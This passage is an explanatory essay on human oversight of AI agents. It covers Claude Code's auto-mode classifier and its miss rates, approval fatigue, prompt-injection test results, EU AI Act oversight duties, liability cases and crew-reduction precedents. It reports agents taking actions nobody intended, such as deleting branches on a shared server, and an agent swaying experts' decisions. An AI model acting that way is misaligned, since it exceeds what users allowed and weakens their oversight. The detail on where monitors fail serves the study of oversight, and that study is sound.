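2. A fast filter examines riskier actions, such as commands and web requests, and flags anything that might be dangerous.
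3. The model looks again at flagged actions, this time reasoning through them, and either allows or blocks them.
4. After a block, the agent tries a safer route. If it collects three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

In one real case, a developer asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete versions stored on a shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The reviewing model receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it. This partly addresses the concern that two similar AI systems will miss the same problems, though both could still misinterpret the same request.

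In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic's engineers accepted that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checked every action carefully. They recommended it to people who had been skipping the checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

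### Why auto mode became the default

By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with what people typically did, and auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

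People caught only six commands that auto mode had missed. A system that required both a tired human and auto mode to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Careful developers probably do better than that result suggests. The testers were working on an invented project where mistakes had no consequences for them, and someone with access to a company's real customer database has more reason to read each request. But fatigue is a risk in real work too. By August, users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

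Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where the same kind of error is more likely to be serious. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded when the newest Claude models ran with no permission checks, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to these attacks.

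OpenAI reached a similar design within a month of auto mode's launch. Its programming agent, Codex, works in a restricted area of the computer and needs approval to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed approval. A separate AI agent allowed 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. A person approving by hand would have faced all 720 requests, about a hundred harmless ones for every one that deserved refusal, so it isn't surprising that people stop reading them.

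Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests make people less safe by leading them to turn off every restriction. Two competitors describe the same problem, which is good evidence that user convenience changed these products. The vendors had other motives too. Anthropic wants customers to leave its models working for hours, and it reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes human approval as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. These arguments are about speed and output rather than staff cuts, though a manager whose team produces 25% more may well hire fewer people.

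### Who controls the default

Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on its individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. By early December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode was the starting mode on all plans for recent versions of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

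This happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents that autumn in which their agents took actions nobody had intended. Anthropic had announced much of the change in August, so the incidents didn't cause it, but they didn't lead the company to restore approval by default either. That is consistent with its view that people were approving dangerous actions anyway. In auto mode, Claude Code still won't automatically approve certain deletions of critical files, or any action for which the user or employer has written a rule requiring approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

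The vendor chose the new default, but a developer can switch modes with a keystroke, and an administrator can set a different default for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Many workers cannot choose how much autonomy an AI system has. Among the people Lee and colleagues interviewed, the doctors kept the final decision but the bankers did not, and some other workers received their schedules from software. A developer who gives up an approval step chooses to do so to save time, but a banker who never had one did not make that choice. The Claude Code data show how people behave when they control the setting, which may be a poor guide to workplaces where a manager controls it.

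### Do people catch mistakes when they still have a check?

People may check an agent's code carefully but not the actions they let it take. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 people who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They may have thought the finished code mattered more, but it won't show if the agent sent a password to another server while writing it.

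People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code so that the agent could present its whole plan for approval before starting. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. This is partly as it should be, since most single actions are harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people think about plans and approve most single actions with little thought.

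If people concentrate on plans and other matters of judgement, they need to judge independently of the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested whether experts do. Fifty policy evaluation specialists used an AI agent to analyse data and recommended whether to continue a programme. The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

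The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The coin flips for the four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the most common recommendation. More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

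Both options were defensible, so they weren't making mistakes, and they might have resisted a bad argument. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. Still, Herdagdelen and colleagues show how a person can approve every important decision but have little influence on the result, while a company that counted approvals would record full human control.

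### More cases for the same reviewers

Even an attentive reviewer runs out of time if the work grows and the team doesn't. The refund desk's three reviewers have 500 hours a month between them, which gives each of 10,000 cases three minutes. If the shop grows but hires nobody, the time per case is

500 × 3,600 / (number of cases) seconds

Suppose the agent still gets 4% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of those errors when they have three minutes and proportionally fewer when they have less time.

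| Cases a month | Seconds per case | Agent's errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180 | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 800 | 280 | 520 |
| 50,000 | 36 | 2,000 | 280 | 1,720 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 4,000 | 280 | 3,720 |

The real relationship won't be this neat. Reviewers may catch the obvious errors in the first half-minute, in which case they would do better than the table suggests, or half a minute may be too short to open the order at all. But the shop in this example has reduced its oversight by not hiring, even though nobody has lost a job or changed an approval setting and a person still approves every refund. Most of the customer service leaders Gartner surveyed were already serving more customers with the same staff, so not hiring could weaken oversight more often than layoffs do.

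The shop could again catch far more errors by choosing which cases to review. Of 50,000 cases, about 10,000 would be in the risky group, and the same three people could spend three minutes on each of those. The agent gets 15% of them wrong, so reviewers would catch 70% of 1,500 errors, or 1,050, instead of 280. They would no longer see the other 40,000 cases, which contain about 500 errors. If a rule required a person to approve every refund, the shop could not make this change without hiring more reviewers.

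### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that more time and better settings won't be enough, because using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Part of the problem is immediate, since users want the task finished but must also check the work, and agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People then take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests.

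The longer-term problem is that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Someone who starts a career supervising agents may never learn the work well enough to judge it, as Catalini and colleagues also predict.

Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could affect later agents, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, later systems may produce more confident summaries that hide more of what matters.

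They consider the objection that people will learn to use agents sensibly, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They partly accept that better tools would help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and still make people trust the agent more.

The evidence is much stronger for tiredness than for lasting damage. Anthropic's testers became worse at spotting dangerous commands within a single session, which fits the argument about fatigue, but a break might have restored their attention. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that people lose skills largely on research into other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays. A better test would follow the same reviewers for a year or two, some with agents and some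 without. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often, which doesn't fit the idea that use makes people passive, though they may just have been attempting harder tasks.

### Should a person have to approve every action?

In its February study, Anthropic advised governments against requiring a person to approve every action, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules about whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but its later experiment supports its objection to requiring approval for every action, since hardly anyone caught the dangerous command after 50 requests.

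The evidence that monitoring works better is weaker. Anthropic has found that experienced users interrupt more, but it hasn't shown what share of serious mistakes they catch. Its experiment compared an automated check with people who approved individual actions, and didn't include people who watched the agent work. Mitchell and colleagues would expect those people to lose track of what was happening, because humans are bad at passive monitoring.

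Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic more than the two sides' conclusions suggest. They also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, with machines checking whatever doesn't require judgement. They recommend explicit approval before consequential steps, and Anthropic tells its own customers to review high-stakes changes. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but most of that objection would not apply to a law that required approval for only a few consequential ones.

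They differ more on what employers owe the people who do the checking. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to give reviewers regular breaks, rotate them between tasks, remove targets that reward fast approval, and have them do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills. At the refund desk, the three reviewers could spend a tenth of their time, 50 hours a month, handling refunds themselves. At ten minutes each, they would handle 300 cases, which would otherwise have taken 15 hours to review. The practice adds 35 hours of work a month, at a cost of $1,400. Many shops could afford that, but the desk would then need more than three people, so a manager who has promised to run it with three or fewer would have to refuse.

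Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the agent's results to see whether reviewers notice, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Checking 50 false cases a month, at three minutes each, would take the refund desk two and a half hours and cost $100. The shop could then roughly estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, instead of guessing. But the test would also put the reviewers under surveillance, and a manager looking for jobs to cut could use low scores to justify dismissing them instead of giving them more time.

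## Who can overrule the buyer on where the human sits?

Most buyers of AI agents can drop a human approval step by changing a setting, and many Claude Code users have. An employer that screens job applicants or an airline that wants smaller crews has less freedom, because lawmakers, courts, regulators, unions or suppliers may require a person where the buyer would remove one. Their reasons include safety, jobs and fear of being sued, and they don't always agree.

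### How EU law divides oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and splits the oversight duties between the vendor and the buyer.

Article 14 requires a vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The vendor can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor of hiring software could add a screen on which a recruiter has to confirm each rejection. Or it could let the software reject applicants automatically and state in the instructions that a recruiter must check a sample every day.

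The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a vendor that makes a product more autonomous may also have to strengthen the oversight.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, buyers must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. This duty to inform is much weaker than the Norwegian data agreements, which gave the union a part in the decision.

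Together, the two articles let a vendor overrule a buyer. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to check a sample every day, a buyer who skips the check is breaking the law. But Article 26 also leaves buyers free to organise their own staff, and it sets no minimum number of reviewers or minutes per case. If applications triple and the buyer hires nobody, its recruiter has a third of the time for each rejection but the same competence and authority. Whether the buyer still complies would depend on how a regulator or court interprets "necessary support".

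Article 14 of the AI Act requires human approval in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the buyer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum. For other high-risk systems, monitoring with a stop button may be enough, so Anthropic's objection to laws that require a person to approve every action doesn't apply to most of the Act.

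### Which systems the law covers, and when

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that vendors need were late.

| Type of system | Example | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | Software that ranks job applicants | From 2 December 2027 |
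| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | A medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | A factory robot | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before their start date | Hiring software sold in 2026 | Only if the design later changes significantly |
| Systems intended for public authorities | Software that assesses benefit claims | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design stays the same |

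The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A refund desk probably falls outside them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The classification depends on the use, so the same agent could become high-risk if the shop started using it to choose which customers may buy on credit.

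The exemption for older systems gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline. It may not protect AI agents for long, since vendors keep replacing the models inside them, but it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which partly determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a feature that serves only efficiency or "automation convenience" no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer can therefore add a purely labour-saving feature to many products without taking on these oversight duties.

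Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists and that someone has been trained, but it would not have revealed how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Some companies do less than a checklist would require. IAPP reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

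### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Courts can influence human checks without requiring them, by deciding who pays for mistakes. In the best-known case, the buyer, Air Canada, had to pay. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral when the airline's chatbot wrongly indicated that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada then refused Moffatt's claim.

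Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The chatbot was part of the airline's website. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The airline said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

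The decision, from a small-claims tribunal, doesn't bind other courts. But Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools, so other courts could well agree with it. The decision lets companies choose how to take care. An airline could have staff review answers about refunds, test the chatbot more thoroughly, or stop it from discussing fares at all.

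Liability may add little to a buyer's costs. If one misled customer in a hundred sues and wins $650, the airline pays an average of $6.50 in damages per wrong answer, although each customer loses far more. *L* in the cost rule for reviews would then rise by only that $6.50. Liability would do more to protect human checks where customers can easily complain or sue as a group.

### Can the vendor be liable too?

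Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, a large maker of HR software, and never got one. The rejections often arrived within minutes. In 2023 Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination.

American employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its software had put protected groups at a disadvantage. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than mechanically apply employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

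Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions. In November 2026 it asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features and that recruiters choose whom to reject. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

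Chang's law essay *Algorithm as Agent* uses much the same facts against Workday. An agent normally works under someone else's control, which seems to be a problem for Mobley, because employers can't inspect the software's rules or supervise it as it runs. Chang replies that an employer only needs the right to control its agent, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, overrule individual rejections or cancel the contract. Workday presents the software's settings as proof that it didn't decide, but Chang argues that they help make Workday the employers' agent.

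Taken alone, this argument would cover too many companies, since customers can configure or cancel almost any software. Chang therefore adds a second test of how much weight the software has in the decision. A vendor whose system scores applicants could be liable, while one that only stores their applications would not be. This boundary seems sensible, but a score has more weight the more closely recruiters follow it. The vendor's liability could then depend on how carefully its customers' recruiters read applications.

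No court has yet decided whether Workday is liable. In mid-2026, Judge Lin largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. The judge will hear both of Workday's November motions on 9 March 2027.

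If Mobley wins, vendors will have a financial reason to care about human checks, whatever buyers want. Liability would work like the penalty *k* in the vendor's handover rule, making a vendor less willing to let its system decide doubtful cases. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* notes that the court emphasised Mobley's allegation that the software made decisions without meaningful human oversight. A worried vendor might require a recruiter to confirm every rejection. That could improve decisions, or it could just create a record that the recruiter made them rather than the software.

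### Contracts that make the buyer supervise

Contracts already assign some of this supervision. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as employment, credit and insurance without human review. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review Claude's advice or decisions in several such fields before they reach consumers.

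In principle, these terms let a model developer overrule every buyer further down the chain, including one that bought its agent from another company. They are harder to enforce, because a developer can't easily tell when a customer has stopped reviewing an agent's results. When Anthropic studied its customers' agents, it could not see whether anyone reviewed the results afterwards.

The terms are useful to the developer even if it never enforces them. If a customer lets an agent reject loan applications without human review and an applicant sues, the developer can point out that the customer broke the contract. Vendors can also ask customers to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from lawsuits. SGR expects vendors and employers to fight over such clauses if courts hold vendors liable. A vendor with a strong indemnity would have less reason to build good checks, because the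 buyer would pay for the system's mistakes.

A vendor may sell an agent as a way to employ fewer people, but require in its terms of use that the buyer have someone review the agent's decisions. A buyer who budgeted for fewer staff would probably skip the review or give it to someone who already has a full-time job.

### Keeping a reviewer to take the blame

A company can still use a reviewer who has no time to review as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving complex automated systems and their media coverage. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its summary of her work that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

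Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, gives three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber case is the closest to an AI agent with a human supervisor. The car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

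Vasquez bore some of the blame. US accident investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive person could probably have prevented the crash. But they also criticised Uber for failing to deal with people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or noticed that Vasquez wasn't watching the road.

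The same incentive could affect the refund desk. Suppose the shop has an employee approve all 10,000 refunds a month at ten seconds each. This takes about 28 hours and costs $1,111, compared with $20,000 for proper reviews. If the employee catches only 2% of the agent's 400 errors, the approvals prevent $400 of losses, so the shop loses $711 a month on them. It would still keep the approvals if it expected to save more than $711 a month in legal costs and embarrassment by having a human sign off.

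A nominal reviewer offers less legal protection than this suggests. In most countries employers are liable for mistakes their employees make at work, so a customer could sue the shop no matter who clicked "approve". The tribunal in Moffatt likewise refused to let Air Canada pass responsibility to a chatbot. A nominal reviewer is probably more useful to managers who want to explain an error to their superiors, and to vendors who want to argue that the buyer made the decision. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, appointing a reviewer without real authority or support would also breach it.

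Elish's cases show who was blamed after accidents. They don't show that companies deliberately hire people to take the blame, and nobody seems to have counted how many do. The idea still matters for measuring oversight, because liability could lead companies to add approval steps while reviewers give each one less attention.

### How airliners lost the third crew member

Aviation has had to decide for decades how many people should supervise an automated machine. Until the early 1980s, most large long-distance airliners had two pilots and a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. As computers took over much of this monitoring, manufacturers could design cockpits for two people and airlines could save a salary on every flight.

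The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wanted to keep three crew members in the cockpit. At some airlines, including United, it had won a third crew member on the Boeing 737, although regulators had certified the aircraft for two. Those airlines therefore paid for a person whom neither the manufacturer nor the regulators required. The union argued that the third crew member made flying safer, but it also had jobs to protect.

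By 1981 the dispute threatened to disrupt air travel, and President Reagan appointed a task force chaired by John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration, to settle it. In July the task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets and that safety did not justify adding a third. The union accepted the result.

Boeing was then building its first 767s, with three-person cockpits. After the report, airlines switched their orders to the two-person version, and Boeing converted aircraft it had already built. The exception was Ansett, an Australian airline whose unions insisted on a flight engineer. Boeing delivered Ansett's first 767s with a third crew station, and no other airline operated the model that way.

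In this case the airlines' wish to save wages influenced the design, but only after the task force had removed the union's main objection. Boeing was willing to sell either cockpit. Capability also mattered, since an airline could hardly have flown an older jet without an engineer to work the panel. The task force judged only safety, so its conclusion is some evidence that the third person had become unnecessary as well as expensive.

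Ansett's order shows that unions can change what a manufacturer builds even when the regulator doesn't require the change. But they won the special cockpit only for one airline's small fleet, and the two-person cockpit became standard everywhere else.

### One pilot at the controls

Airlines and manufacturers have since looked at reducing the crew again. On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting while two fly. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so some routes could be flown with two pilots instead of three. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault worked on aircraft that might allow this.

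In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research on the idea. It concluded that nobody could yet show that flying this way was as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

Much of the difficulty had to do with people rather than flying ability. A lone pilot may fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing. Nobody cross-checks that pilot's decisions, and the pilot must leave the controls unattended to use the toilet. The resting pilot can be called back, but may be slow and confused for several minutes after waking. This kind of handover is especially hard because the person taking over has not been following the flight and may have very little time.

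EASA did not rule the idea out permanently. It recommended developing more advanced cockpit systems and gaining experience with them first in aircraft that still have two pilots. A buyer with a headcount target would prefer almost the reverse order, because under EASA's approach the airline would pay for the new technology years before it could save any wages.

An airline also can't avoid the decision by changing a setting. It needs permission for both the aircraft and how it is operated, and an inspector can see how many pilots are on board, whereas office software has no equivalent checks. The AI Act won't regulate this directly in aviation, but the 2026 amendments require future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements into account, including those on human oversight.

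Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI agents. Airliner accidents are public and can kill hundreds of people, so regulators have good data and strong public support. They get neither when an AI agent wrongly refuses refunds to a few hundred customers. Two pilots also watch both the automation and each other, whereas people reviewing refund decisions usually work on separate cases.

### A truck maker puts a person back

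In the spring of 2025, Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, which Texas law allowed. But within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks.

PACCAR said it asked for the person because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the company did not think it needed the person for safety but had respected a long-standing partner's request. The person was an observer and would not drive. Aurora's software remained responsible for the whole journey, including emergencies.

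Much of a driverless truck's appeal is the saving on drivers' wages, and a paid observer in the cab cancels much of that saving. Yet neither Aurora nor the companies shipping the freight could insist on an empty cab, because Aurora depended on PACCAR's trucks. A crash, whatever the cause, would have put PACCAR's name in the news, where it could have damaged the company's reputation, and perhaps brought it into court.

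It is less clear how much oversight the observer added. An observer who isn't supposed to drive is closer to a witness than a safety driver, and Aurora already had remote staff who could advise a truck but not steer it. The observer may have done more to reassure PACCAR and the public than to change the risk on the road. A person's presence in a vehicle is therefore a poor measure of oversight, as is an approval button in software.

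PACCAR's power also depended on Aurora having no other truck supplier. Aurora kept observers in its PACCAR trucks through 2025, including on a new route to El Paso. But late that year it announced plans to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, with nobody on board, starting in the second quarter of 2026. A supplier has much less power than a regulator to insist on a human, because it can do so only while its customer has no alternative.

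### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A vendor can also try to set limits for a customer much more powerful than itself. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over how the military could use Claude. The dispute was about who decides on those uses, not about replacing staff. Nobody in it argued that the department wanted autonomous weapons to save on soldiers' wages.

Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in 2025. It accepted most military uses but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use its AI systems for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the vendor.

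Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. He did not rule the weapons out permanently, and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. In effect, Anthropic wanted a human check that its customer could not remove.

The department replied that the law and its own policies already governed these decisions. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but lets commanders and officials decide what is appropriate. The department also objected in principle to a private company having a veto over military operations.

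Both arguments have some force. A vendor knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and a soldier or civilian harmed by an unreliable system has no say in the contract. But Anthropic's managers are not elected, and if a government accepted every supplier's conditions, its policy could depend on which company it had bought from. It would be best for Congress to set the limits, since they would then bind the department whichever model it used.

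In late February Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The designation threatened both the contract and Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day as Trump's order.

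The Air Force had used its purchases to make toolmakers adopt numerical control, and the Defense Department was now using a similar power over AI companies. The department had several suppliers, so one vendor's refusal could not keep a person in control of a weapon. If all of them had refused, a person might have stayed in control, at least until the department built its own model.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Judge Lin, who is also hearing Mobley's case, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation against the company. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were provisional and concerned how the government had punished Anthropic, so they did not settle whether a vendor should be able to decide where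 a military customer needs a human.
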